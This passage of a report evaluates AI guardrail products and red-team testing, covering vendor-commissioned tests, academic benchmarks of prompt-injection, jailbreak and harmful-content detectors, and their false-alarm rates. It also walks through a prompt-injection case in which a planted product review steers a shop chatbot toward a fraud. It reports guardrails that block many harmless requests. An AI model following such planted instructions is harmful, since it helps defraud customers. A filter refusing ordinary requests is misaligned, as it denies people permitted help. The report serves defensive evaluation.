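The other test, which F5 announced in the same post, covered the web firewall and AI Guardrails working together, and they blocked 95% of prompt injections. The same lab therefore found that the same guardrail missed 7 prompt injections in 1,000 in one test and 50 in 1,000 in the other, so a detection rate depends on the test set as well as the product. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a fraudster would need about 100 attempts for an even chance of getting through at the first rate, and 14 at the second. The second test used the categories of OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of the most serious software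 security risks, which counts planted instructions as prompt injection too. That or a different set-up may explain the gap.

F5 deserves some credit for publishing the lower figure. Its claim that adding AI Guardrails raised protection against AI attacks from 19% to 97% is less helpful. The 19% is for the web firewall alone, which was made largely for another job, so the comparison doesn't help a buyer choose between F5, a rival and a free guardrail.

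### Who paid, and who could have kept the result quiet

F5 writes that it "engaged" SecureIQLab and doesn't mention a fee. SecureIQLab's *The Services We Offer* describes three arrangements. Comparative tests of several products are free, and their results are public. Research and development tests cost money, and the lab publishes no report. Tests that the lab calls strategic validation also cost money and lead to a published report, but the underlying data stays confidential. F5's test covered a single product and produced a report, so it fits the last arrangement, and F5 very probably paid. That would make it a commissioned test, meaning a product test that the seller pays for.

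F5's download page calls the assessment 100% independent. Carahsoft, a technology distributor, also describes the testing as independent in its listing for F5's *AI Guardrails Security Efficacy Validation Report*, but doesn't mention that F5 engaged the lab. "Independent" is fair if it means that F5 didn't design the attacks. But F5 chose who would test its product, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose who would inspect them. SecureIQLab tells potential clients that security vendors have seen "a tenfold increase in their overall brand value" through its work.

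None of this is evidence that SecureIQLab tested F5 leniently. Selective publication is a bigger worry, because it misleads buyers even when every test is run honestly. Suppose a guardrail would score above 98% on one in five sets of attacks, simply because some sets suit it. A vendor that commissioned five tests and published only the best result would have a two-in-three chance of getting a score above 98% to advertise.

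SE Labs, a rival lab, has a rule that prevents this. According to its *Public and private testing*, most of its work is private, but the decision on whether to publish a report comes before the test starts. SE Labs also refuses to produce sponsored comparisons of different vendors. F5 doesn't say on its pages whether it committed in advance to publishing whatever SecureIQLab found.

### A comparative test of 18 products

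SecureIQLab planned a more informative, self-funded test for 2026. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 18 products under consideration, including those of F5, Lakera, Google, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. The plan lets the lab buy a product if the vendor doesn't volunteer it, so declining an invitation might not keep a vendor's product out of the test.

The plan has 24 attack scenarios and eight harmless ones. The attacks include a version of the kettle trick in which a chatbot retrieves documents containing hidden instructions. The harmless scenarios resemble attacks, and guardrails are most likely to go wrong on such cases. A guardrail that scored well by blocking everything unusual would fail them. In one harmless scenario, an employee asks about training material that mentions jailbreaks. Others include a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card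 number, and a request to analyze a suspicious message that someone has pasted in.

The lab would test each product with its vendor's recommended default settings and no custom tuning. This suits buyers like the shop, which will probably never change the defaults. A large platform that adjusts its guardrail to its own traffic may get quite different results.

#### How the scoring works

For each attack, a product earns marks for blocking it and for recording it:

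| What the product does | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocks the attack and logs it | 100% |
| Blocks the attack without a useful log | 75% |
| Lets the attack through but logs it | 25% |
| Neither blocks nor logs it | 0% |

This can rank a guardrail that lets through three attacks in ten above one that blocks them all. A guardrail that blocked every attack but logged none would score 75%, while one that blocked and logged 70% of attacks, and only logged the other 30%, would score 77.5%. SecureIQLab also plans to weight results by risk, which could change the order, but the plan doesn't include the weights.

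Giving extra marks for logs can be justified because a company that reads them can delete a planted review before it harms more people. The extra marks are worthless to a shop where nobody reads the logs. The marking scheme also covers only attacks. SecureIQLab says it will analyse false positives, but the plan doesn't explain how many marks a product loses for blocking a harmless message.

The choice of scenarios reflects the interests of security departments. Only two of the 24 attack scenarios are mainly about toxic or harmful content, while five concern personal, payment or other sensitive data. Products get separate marks for ease of operation if they connect to a company's existing security systems, and a standalone tool can get 0% for integration. These priorities are sensible for a bank, but a company whose chatbot talks to teenagers would learn much less from the final score about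 the harms it has most reason to fear.

#### Disputes and withdrawals

SecureIQLab shows vendors their preliminary results and gives them two weeks to dispute them. Vendors who think the lab set up their product wrongly can submit evidence, and the lab may retest. Any change in scoring must apply to every vendor, and SecureIQLab makes the final decision. A process like this is necessary because a lab that misconfigures a guardrail will publish a misleading score.

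A vendor can ask to withdraw until the dispute phase ends, so it can do so after seeing its scores. SecureIQLab accepts three grounds: the product falls outside the test's scope, it is not yet on general sale, or the lab decides that publication wouldn't serve the public interest. A bad score is not itself a ground for withdrawal, although the public-interest ground gives the lab a good deal of discretion. If a vendor withdraws a product after testing, the lab lists the product as "Tested, not published".

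The label is better than saying nothing. Under the full disclosure principle, buyers should assume the worst about a product with the label. That assumption might sometimes be unfair, because an unfinished product that the lab should never have tested could get the same label as one that failed badly.

The plan follows a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body whose members include testing labs and security vendors. Compliance with the standard doesn't guarantee that every result is published. In a 2025 test by another lab, MRG Effitas, the security company Trend Micro objected to the choice of product and asked to be left out of the report. The lab agreed, even though the dispute phase was over, and AMTSO (2025) still confirmed the test as compliant. Trend Micro's objection may have been valid. AMTSO disclosed the removal in its compliance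 report, but a buyer who read only the lab's results might miss it.

#### Selling the right to advertise

SecureIQLab says that vendors' participation has no influence on scores, but it sells them marketing rights to the results afterwards. Vendors with good results are the most likely to pay, so SecureIQLab would earn little from a test in which all 18 did badly and more from one that gave most of them something good to advertise. SecureIQLab's *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap* describes badges that vendors can use on their websites and in advertising. The four ranks are Leader, Contender, Visionary and Upcomer, so even the lowest has a positive name.

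An earlier test suggests that SecureIQLab will still publish poor scores. In 2025 it used its own money to test cloud firewalls from 12 vendors and announced a gap of 62 percentage points between the best and the worst. That is far more useful to a buyer than a single high score. Vendors still choose which results to repeat. Palo Alto Networks' *SecureIQLab Report* says that the company "dominates testing" and is one of only eight vendors to pass a resiliency evaluation, though its footnote gives the number of vendors compared as 11.

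AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date for the test of AI security products. No results seem to have been published by early December. The plan lets the dates move if vendors are unavailable or need time to fix weaknesses, so a delay would not mean that anyone had blocked publication. Without the test results, however, buyers have F5's commissioned result and nothing to compare it with.

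| | F5's test of AI Guardrails | SecureIQLab's comparative test, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the attacks? | SecureIQLab | SecureIQLab |
| Were there harmless messages? | F5's public pages give no figure | Yes, in eight scenarios |
| Which settings? | F5's public pages don't say | Each vendor's recommended defaults |
| Who paid? | Very probably F5 | SecureIQLab, which then sells marketing rights |
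| Who could stop publication? | F5's public pages don't say | SecureIQLab, on three grounds |
| Can buyers compare products? | No | Yes, among up to 18 |

### Rankings that sellers publish

Some vendors publish their own rankings. F5's research arm ranks AI models each month by how well they resist attack. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93.08 and xAI's Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25. It concluded that the leading models were becoming more alike in ability but not in security. For example, GLM-5.2, a freely available model from the Chinese developer Zai, came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 in ability but scored only 46.58 for security.

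F5 is scoring models here, not its own guardrail, but it sells protection for those models. A low score gives buyers a reason to buy that protection, so F5 benefits if they think models are insecure. The high scores work against that interest to some extent, because a deployer could choose a safer model and spend less on guardrails. The ranking is probably more reliable for the order of the models than for how much danger a given score represents.

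Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) ranks more than 100 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Adversa, which sells security testing for AI systems, calls this the first independent security rating of its kind. The company has no agent of its own to promote, but it would gain customers if companies worried more about their agents. It lists contributors from OWASP and the US standards agency NIST, among others, and has released the method as open source, so outsiders can examine how it turns evidence into scores. They can't do that with F5's 98.36%. They might disagree with Adversa about which risks belong in the rating.

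### Vendors help to write the criteria

A vendor can influence buyers more deeply by helping to define a good guardrail. In March 2026 the testing firm NSS Labs published two papers on AI security for large companies, which it had developed with Amazon Web Services, F5, Microsoft and others. The first argues that securing the model alone isn't enough, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *NSS Labs Issues Whitepapers on Enterprise AI Governance, Launches Testing Initiative* (2026). The second lists questions for buyers to ask vendors, mostly about guardrails.

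All three of the named companies sell guardrails. The first paper's argument is reasonable, and the kettle review is an example of an attack that a company might not want to rely on the model alone to stop. But the argument also helps sell guardrails, and these companies have little reason to dwell on cheaper alternatives, such as not letting the chatbot read reviews at all.

F5's *Setting the standard* (2026) presents the papers as a guide for practitioners rather than a sales pitch, and F5 hopes that businesses will use them as a reference point. "We don't yet have broadly accepted, rigorous standards", the company writes, adding that buyers struggle to tell effective products from good marketing. F5's release on Business Wire says that the framework calls for independent, adversarial testing under changing conditions. Five days later, F5 announced its 98.36% result without giving a false-positive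 rate. On the same day, NSS Labs announced its own testing programme, explaining that nobody had yet validated guardrails independently through standardised tests.

The new programme covers what NSS Labs calls AI protection systems. Keysight, a maker of testing equipment, is the lead partner. NSS Labs invited security vendors and their customers to comment on its draft method. NSS Labs' *AI security is moving fast. Evaluation isn't. That's a problem* says the company worked on the method with the "major players" in the market. Vendors can point out technical mistakes that customers would miss, but they can also argue for tests that suit their products. A start-up with an unusual approach may not be represented.

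NSS Labs limits this influence by not showing vendors all the test cases in advance, as it explained when it released the method in April. A vendor that knew the exact attacks could train its guardrail to recognise them without improving its protection against other attacks. SecureIQLab publishes the names and aims of its scenarios but asks readers to contact it for the details. This secrecy protects the value of a test but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the attacks were any good.

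F5 promotes another set of criteria. On the page for *A buyer's framework for evaluating AI guardrails*, it offers a guide by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, with a scorecard that companies can use when they invite bids. F5 says there that vendors rarely back their claims with reproducible proof. The guide uses F5 AI Guardrails as its worked example, and F5 doesn't say whether it paid for the guide. Even if the criteria are sound, buyers who learn what a guardrail should do from a description of F5's product will probably find that the product meets most of them.

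### What only the vendors can see

Vendors have a good answer to some of these complaints. A company that protects many customers sees the attacks criminals are currently using, while a laboratory has to invent or collect its attacks. F5 says that it, Amazon and Microsoft see attack patterns and deployment failures that most vendors never encounter. A standard written without them might test for outdated attacks.

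But a vendor mostly sees the attacks that its product flags. If a planted review gets through and the shop doesn't notice, the vendor may never learn of it. Traffic data is therefore better for spotting new versions of known attacks than for finding what the guardrail misses. Labs could partly solve this by collecting recent attacks from several vendors and testing each product on the attacks the others supplied.

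Vendors also need somebody to test them because, as NSS Labs points out, those with strong products have no consistent way to prove it. An obvious response is to pay an outside lab, which at least brings in people who didn't build the product. F5 might reasonably object to criticism from competitors that have published less.

Public tests can improve products as well as rank them. In November 2025, the non-profit CyberRatings.org, which uses NSS Labs as its tester, published results for seven firewalls. According to Inside Cybersecurity, the tests included 5,752 ways of disguising an attack and 6,481 harmless samples, which shows that a lab can measure false alarms on a large scale. Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks each had a product rated "Caution". Both companies wrote new versions and submitted them for retesting, and within three weeks NSS Labs had raised both ratings to "Recommended".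 Customers got better firewalls much sooner than they might have without the tests. However, the new ratings apply only to the new versions, and the vendors knew by then which weaknesses the lab had found.

Security is also a good reason to keep some results private. If F5 published the 323 attacks that AI Guardrails missed, criminals could start using them immediately. F5 could publish a false-positive rate without giving criminals any attacks to use.

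## Independent tests of guardrail products

Buyers can find false-positive rates and comparisons between rival products in academic tests. The three broadest come from the University of Edinburgh and from researchers linked to the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris. None of their authors works for a guardrail vendor.

### Seven products out of thirteen

Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, found 13 guardrails, nine of them closed-source. They could download the four open-source products but had to ask the sellers for access to the others. Their results include only three closed-source products: Lakera Guard, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and CalypsoAI's Moderator.

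Sellers who expect to do badly have the most reason not to reply, so the three commercial products may be better than the average of the nine.

The Edinburgh test used 500 prompts written for four imaginary applications, including a translator and a personal finance chatbot. Of these, 379 were attacks and 121 were harmless, though 30 of the harmless prompts resembled attacks. Palit and Woods also ran the products on a public collection of 263 attacks and 399 harmless prompts from the company deepset. They tested two of LangKit's scanners separately and, for comparison, asked GPT-3.5, a general model from OpenAI, whether each prompt was malicious.

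| Product | Free or commercial | Detection rate, Edinburgh prompts | False-positive rate, Edinburgh prompts | Detection rate, deepset prompts | False-positive rate, deepset prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuff | Free | 84% | 68% | 76% | 29% |
| LLM Guard | Free | 60% | 12% | 41% | 1% |
| Vigil | Free | 52% | 9% | 45% | 1% |
| Lakera Guard | Commercial | 50% | 6% | 71% | 1% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | Commercial | 36% | 7% | 39% | 0% |
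| CalypsoAI Moderator | Commercial | 30% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| LangKit, similarity scanner | Free | 22% | 10% | 54% | 19% |
| LangKit, canary scanner | Free | 13% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | General model | 94% | 44% | 95% | 43% |

The best commercial product, Lakera's, let half of the Edinburgh attacks through. Its lead over the other two is probably not due to chance, because with 379 attacks the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about five percentage points. The three products' false-positive rates are too close to rank, because they come from only seven, eight and ten false alarms.

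In tests by Palit and Woods, paid guardrails were not clearly better than free ones at detecting attacks. LLM Guard, a free product from Protect AI, caught more attacks than Lakera, a commercial product, but raised twice as many false alarms. Lakera was faster, taking less than a tenth of a second per prompt, compared with 1.6 seconds for LLM Guard and 29 seconds for Rebuff. Palit and Woods also found outdated documentation and code among the free tools.

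Placing the application's own instructions in front of each prompt changed the results. Lakera's detection rate rose to 71% and its false-positive rate to 14%. LLM Guard got worse on both measures, catching 56% of the attacks and flagging 36% of the harmless prompts. How a deployer connects a guardrail can therefore matter as much as which guardrail it chooses.

The source of the attacks mattered even more. Without the application's instructions, Lakera missed 22% of the attacks from one automated generator and 86% of those from another. Palit and Woods warn that these subgroups are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

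The testers also admit that researchers' work inspired their attacks, so it's unclear how closely the set resembles criminals' attacks. Three quarters of the prompts were malicious, whereas nearly all messages to a real chatbot are harmless.

### Better scores on public data

Every product's accuracy (the share of all prompts it sorted correctly) was higher on the deepset prompts. Palit and Woods suggest that the deepset attacks are simpler and that many of the products may have been trained on them.

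Accuracy is a poor guide here because the two collections contain different proportions of harmless prompts. A guardrail that never flagged anything would score 24% on the Edinburgh prompts and 60% on deepset's. LangKit's canary scanner flagged almost nothing, and its accuracy rose from 34% on the Edinburgh prompts to 61% on deepset's even though its detection rate fell from 13% to 2%.

The detection rates are more mixed. All three commercial products and one free scanner caught a larger share of the deepset attacks, but the other four free tools caught a smaller share. If the deepset attacks were simply easier, most of the free tools should have done better too. Training on the public collection could explain why only some products did better, but Palit and Woods could not check what the commercial products had been trained on.

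### CalypsoAI's 30% and F5's 98.36%

F5 bought CalypsoAI after the Edinburgh test and now advertises that AI Guardrails blocked 98.36% of attacks. Comparing that figure with the Edinburgh result does not show that F5 greatly improved the product or that its figure is inflated.

The Edinburgh paper and F5's announcement describe different software. Even if F5 built AI Guardrails on CalypsoAI's technology, the announcement came at least ten months after the paper, which is long enough to retrain a guardrail.

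The tests also used different attacks, which can greatly affect the results. CalypsoAI's product caught none of the attacks from one of the four Edinburgh sources and 63% of those from another, so a tester could have obtained almost any figure in between by changing the mix of sources.

The settings may also have differed. CalypsoAI's product flagged 8% of the harmless Edinburgh prompts, but F5's public pages don't include a comparable figure for AI Guardrails. A buyer therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from better detection and how much from a stricter setting. To find out, someone would have to run both products on the same new attacks and harmless messages.

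### Asking a general model instead

GPT-3.5 raised far too many false alarms to be a practical guardrail, but newer general models do much better. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares six of them with five specialised products in a test called BELLS. The general models received a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

The test had 330 harmless prompts, 330 plainly worded harmful prompts in 11 categories, and more than 4,000 disguised versions of harmful prompts. These are some of the results, from January and February 2025:

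| System | Type | Plain harmful prompts caught | Disguised harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo (Nvidia) | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | Specialised | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
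| Prompt Guard (Meta) | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard (Protect AI) | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard caught four fifths of the disguised prompts but almost none of the plain ones. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that such products recognise the patterns of familiar attacks without understanding the request.

The comparison is a little unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which mainly look for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Mariaccia and colleagues knew this, but argue that a filter in real use must handle every kind of misuse. Buyers could also mistake these tools for general filters. A company that relied on Prompt Guard alone would have almost no protection against someone who simply asked for something harmful.

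The contrast between general and specialised systems is less clear for NeMo, because the version in the test was a general model, GPT-3.5, with elaborate instructions. GPT-4 did better overall with very short instructions.

All six general models ranked above all five products on the overall BELLS score, which gives half its weight to avoiding false alarms and a quarter to each detection rate. The order is uncertain in the middle, where Mistral Large, the lowest-ranked general model, scored 0.825 and NeMo scored 0.820, a gap much smaller than the margin of error on either score. GPT-4's first place is also somewhat less reliable because GPT-4 did the initial labelling of the test prompts. Two human experts reviewed the harmful prompts, but the final labels may still match GPT-4's classifications more often than another model's.

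In the same study, models often answered prompts that they classified as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 30% of cases and Mistral Large in more than half. A deployer could therefore stop some misuse without a safety vendor by first asking the model it already rents whether a message is harmful, though this takes extra time and money.

### Specialised filters catch up on harmful content

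A larger test revised these conclusions within about a year. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. Mariaccia had also led the earlier study. Access was again a problem, because the researchers couldn't reach two commercial guardrails and the free quotas for some others were too small for a single run of the test.

The best specialised filters now matched the best general models at content moderation, which here means spotting plainly worded harmful requests and harmful answers. Qwen3Guard, a free filter from Alibaba's Qwen team, caught 94.9% of 1,100 harmful requests and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, caught 93.5% and flagged about one of the harmless ones. The difference in detection is small enough to be due to chance. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per request and gpt-oss-120b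 took 0.72. Across all the systems, the typical specialised filter was about five times faster than the typical general model.

The choice of products probably explains much of the change. Several of the five products in the first test were built to detect attacks, while the second test included many newer filters trained on categories of harmful content.

Other well-known filters did much worse. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 70% of the harmful requests, one of Microsoft's Azure services caught 53% in a single run, and Google's ShieldGemma-2B caught 18%. Lakera Guard caught 90%, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless requests, which Waibl and colleagues had chosen to be ordinary questions that nobody could reasonably object to.

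Averages also conceal gaps in particular categories. OpenAI's free moderation service caught 74% of the harmful requests overall but only 38% of those involving manipulation, a category that includes scams and phishing. The online shop with the fraudulent kettle review would care about that category more than most. The service may do badly on it because OpenAI chose to build it around other categories, but the shop would be exposed to fraud whatever the reason.

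A single setting can change a guardrail's result by more than the gap between rival products. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Its rate is 94.9% when "controversial" counts as harmful, but would fall to 82.3% if a deployer let controversial requests through.

The same product can even err in opposite directions in different tests. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, ShieldGemma-2B missed most harmful requests and flagged no harmless ones. *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guardrail models, reports that the ShieldGemma series blocked safe content far more often than it missed unsafe content. The two tests used different material, since *TRACE* covers the prompts, reasoning and answers of models that reason step by step.

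Cost depends largely on how a deployer runs the filter. At the prices in *BELLS-O*, checking a million answers with GPT-5.2 would cost about $950. Qwen3Guard would cost about $86 if it checked them one at a time on a rented processor, and about $11 in large batches. The deployer would also need someone to set up Qwen3Guard.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

General models again outperformed specialised detectors on jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues tested them on about 17,000 jailbreak prompts and 1,945 harmless requests, most of them written in the style of a jailbreak. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless look-alikes. GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% of the jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the look-alikes. Every specialised detector flagged more than a quarter of the look-alikes.

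Waibl and colleagues count flagging a harmless prompt that resembles a jailbreak as a mistake because they want guardrails to detect harmful intent, but this is debatable. A vendor could reply that honest customers rarely phrase their questions like jailbreaks, and that little harm comes from blocking the few who do. The 81.9% is also an average over three collections, and in one of them all 836 harmless prompts contain the same sentence. But the vendor's reply doesn't explain why Lakera flagged a fifth of the ordinary requests in the content moderation test.

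Newer general models don't necessarily catch more jailbreaks. In five of six comparisons, the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms, but in three of those five it also caught fewer jailbreaks. GPT-5.4, for example, flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, fewer than GPT-5.2, but it caught only 86.4% of the actual jailbreaks.

Two dedicated detectors ranked highest on prompt injection. PIGuard, which is free, caught 92.1% of the attacks and flagged 0.3% of the harmless prompts. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of the attacks but flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2% of the attacks.

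Most of that lead comes from the same deepset collection that Palit and Woods suspected some products had been trained on. PIGuard caught 85% of the deepset attacks, compared with 50% for the best general model. On the other collection, also public, the gap was only 99% to 96%. The wording of the question may also have disadvantaged the general models. Waibl and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful, but many of the deepset injections try to take over a model for a trivial purpose. A general model that called such a prompt harmless answered correctly, but the test counted its answer as a miss. With a better question and new attacks, the dedicated detectors' lead could shrink or disappear.

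Both research teams used the same 662 prompts from the deepset collection, which allows an unusual comparison. LLM Guard performed almost identically in the two studies, catching 41% of the attacks in the first and 40% in the second, with a false-positive rate of about 1% in both. Lakera Guard's detection rate rose from 71% to 92%, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.7% (roughly three false alarms) to 16% (roughly 64).

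LLM Guard's results were steady, so the two teams are unlikely to have measured in very different ways. It is more likely that Lakera had changed its product or default setting, or that the teams had chosen different settings. Palit and Woods recorded that Lakera updated its product daily. Tests of a guardrail that runs on the vendor's servers can go out of date quickly, and customers may not notice when its behaviour changes.

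### Contaminated test data

A product can also have an unfair advantage on a test it has never seen. In the first run of the *BELLS-O* content moderation test, a small general model from the French developer Mistral caught about 97% of the harmful requests and came first by a wide margin. The result looked suspicious because Waibl and colleagues had used a modified Mistral model to write some of the test prompts. They concluded that the model was recognising the writing style of a related model.

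To check, they had an unrelated model reword the 380 harmful prompts that the Mistral relative had written. The Mistral model's detection rate fell by three percentage points, to about 94%, and no other system's score changed much. Three percent of the 1,100 prompts is 33, and all of the change came from the 380 reworded prompts, so the model's detection rate on those must have fallen by roughly nine points.

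Some contamination may remain because Claude Haiku 4.5 helped select which computer-written prompts to keep. It later caught 77% of those prompts but only 58% of the ones from other sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a gap of 12 points, while most other systems showed much smaller gaps. Waibl and colleagues say they can't rule out that Haiku favoured prompts that Claude models find easy.

A vendor's own test could easily have the same problem if one model wrote both the training examples and the test attacks. Waibl and colleagues found the fault because they were comparing many systems and one result stood out, which can't happen when a vendor tests only its own product.

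### A million prompts a day

PIGuard and Lakera Guard have similar prompt injection results if a buyer considers only detection. Suppose a large company's chatbot receives a million prompts a day, including 1,000 attacks.

| | PIGuard | Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 921 | 956 |
| Attacks missed | 79 | 44 |
| False alarms | About 3,000 | About 144,000 |
| Share of flagged prompts that are attacks | 24% | 0.7% |

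Lakera would catch 35 more attacks a day but raise about 141,000 more false alarms, or roughly 4,000 for each extra attack caught. If an employee spent one minute on each false alarm, reviewing them would take 2,400 hours a day. If the chatbot refused every flagged prompt, it would reject one harmless message in seven. Few companies would accept that unless a single successful attack was extremely expensive.

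These figures show how rates turn into workloads. They don't predict how either product would perform for a particular company, because the test's harmless prompts are not ordinary customer traffic and Lakera ran on its default settings, which a customer could change. Given the margin of error, PIGuard's rate could be from 0.1% to 0.5%, which would mean 1,000 to 5,000 false alarms a day.

The result could be very different with other material. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how often detectors flag harmless text that software tools return to an AI agent, such as the confirmation of a new password. In one set of tasks, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these texts and would have stopped 60% of the tasks. It flagged harmless prompts in *BELLS-O* about a hundredth as often. At a rate of 29.5%, PIGuard would raise about 295,000 false alarms a day in the example, twice as many as Lakera.

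Performance on ordinary text did not predict this. One of Protect AI's detectors flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs. Other detectors flagged almost none of the tool outputs, so the problem is avoidable. Before buying a guardrail, the online shop could run it on a few thousand of its own genuine reviews and count the alarms. This cheap test wouldn't measure the detection rate, but it would show whether the product was usable.

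The detection rates in the example are probably optimistic as well, since determined attackers regularly defeat detectors that pass fixed tests.

### Specialist fields and other languages

Nearly all the content moderation prompts in *BELLS-O* are in English, and most are short and direct. Two other studies from 2026 covered harder material, but each promotes its authors' own guardrail.

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on financial, medical and legal text whose harmful purpose may be obvious only to someone who knows the jargon. The researchers work at KAIST, a South Korean university, and KakaoBank, an online bank. They report F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100%. On prompts, OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.5%, Microsoft's Azure service 14.1%, and the researchers' own model 93.3%.

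Choi and colleagues built their model's training data and the test with the same process, which gave the model a large advantage. Their comparison of other developers' products is more credible, because they had no stake in which one scored highest. WildGuard, a free model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 84.4% without that advantage. Free models that can interpret a whole sentence therefore seem far better at this material than the two big companies' moderation services.

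Part of that gap may come from different definitions of harm. *ExpGuard* counts unqualified professional advice as harmful, but a general moderation service may never have been meant to block it. Experts checked only the financial prompts' labels, and those experts co-wrote the paper. A bank could reasonably take the study as a warning not to rely on a general filter to catch financial misconduct, without believing the exact scores.

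In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), who work for the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom, adapted Meta's Llama Guard 3 to local usage. On 665 Taiwanese prompts, the original caught 56.4% of the unsafe ones and the adapted version caught 94.0%. The test prompts came from the same pool as the training data, so the adapted version would probably do less well on prompts from other sources.

The original Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of 133 unsafe prompts. About 69% of those took the form of a mocking question that is common on Taiwanese internet forums, and others used local slang or mixed Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien. Meta doesn't list Mandarin among the languages the model supports, so these misses don't contradict its stated language support. Qwen3Guard, which its developers did train on Mandarin, wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts on its stricter setting, 18 of them about politics. Chu and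 colleagues consider such discussion ordinary in Taiwan, though it is sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places. A Taiwanese company that installed Qwen3Guard without checking it would be applying someone else's judgement about which political subjects its customers may raise.

Waibl and colleagues point out that Guardrails AI publishes an index comparing 24 guardrails, with its own products at the top of most categories. Researchers who test their own model also have an interest in it doing well, even if they give it away.

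The Taiwanese study also offers some evidence about what a company can do for itself. Chu and colleagues trained their model on a single workstation. One version needed only 1,078 examples and caught 97.7% of the unsafe prompts, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. The main requirement was people who understood local slang and could agree on which prompts were unsafe.

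## Commercial red teaming and what its reports show

Anyone can check a guardrail's detection rate by running the same messages through it again. A red team's report is harder to check because it lists the attacks that particular testers managed to carry out in a limited time, on the parts of the system the client let them test. The client sets most of these limits before the work starts, so a report with no serious findings may mean that the system is safe or that the client asked for very little testing.

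### From scope to retest

Suppose the online shop hires a red team for ten working days before it launches its chatbot. When they agree on the scope, a shop that mainly fears embarrassing headlines might ask the team to test whether messages typed by customers can produce insults or dangerous advice. A team that kept to this scope would never try the planted kettle review, because it doesn't reach the chatbot through a customer's message. The team's report could be accurate and still not warn the shop about the fraud.

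The shop also decides how much access to give the red team. A team with only the chat window has to guess what instructions the chatbot follows and which documents it fetches, while one that also has the instructions, the logs and a copy of the review database could plant a hundred hostile reviews in an afternoon. If the chatbot can issue refunds or send emails, the team also needs a realistic copy of those functions that is cut off from real customers.

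A vendor can test a model with its guardrail on or off. Testing with it on shows what an attacker would face, and testing with it off exposes weaknesses in the model that the guardrail hides. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for developers and runs public contests in breaking them, does both. Its public contests use models with their guardrails on, while its private ones sometimes use models without them and require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

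The team has less than ten days for testing, because it also has to learn the system and write the report in that time. Mindgard, another vendor of such tests, divides the work into reconnaissance, planning and attack. In the shop's case, the team would find out that the chatbot reads reviews, write reviews designed to exploit this, then plant them and see what the chatbot tells customers. Software can cheaply send thousands of versions of known tricks, but someone still has to notice that the chatbot can be attacked through the reviews.

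Scoring involves more judgement than clients may expect. A chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, so an attack might work once in 20 tries. One team might report that as a weakness, while another might count only attacks that work most of the time. The teams might also disagree about severity if the chatbot repeated the fraudster's telephone number but warned the customer not to share card details.

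After the report, the shop fixes what it can and the team tests again. The shop could block the fraudster's exact wording or stop the chatbot from reading reviews. If the retest repeats only the attacks that worked the first time, both fixes will pass. The team would have to write new attacks to show that blocking the exact wording is nearly worthless.

### How much a clean report is worth

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. The soundness of a claim based on red teaming depends a lot on how hard the team tried, and Gray Swan's contests give some idea of how much effort it takes to find a weakness.

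Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website of safety test results, includes figures for a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. In it, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their rules 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The rate was 0.3% for the toughest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% for the weakest, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt on a model had the same independent chance of success, the chance of finding at least one break would be:

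| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 2.8% (contest average) | 25% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | 70% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

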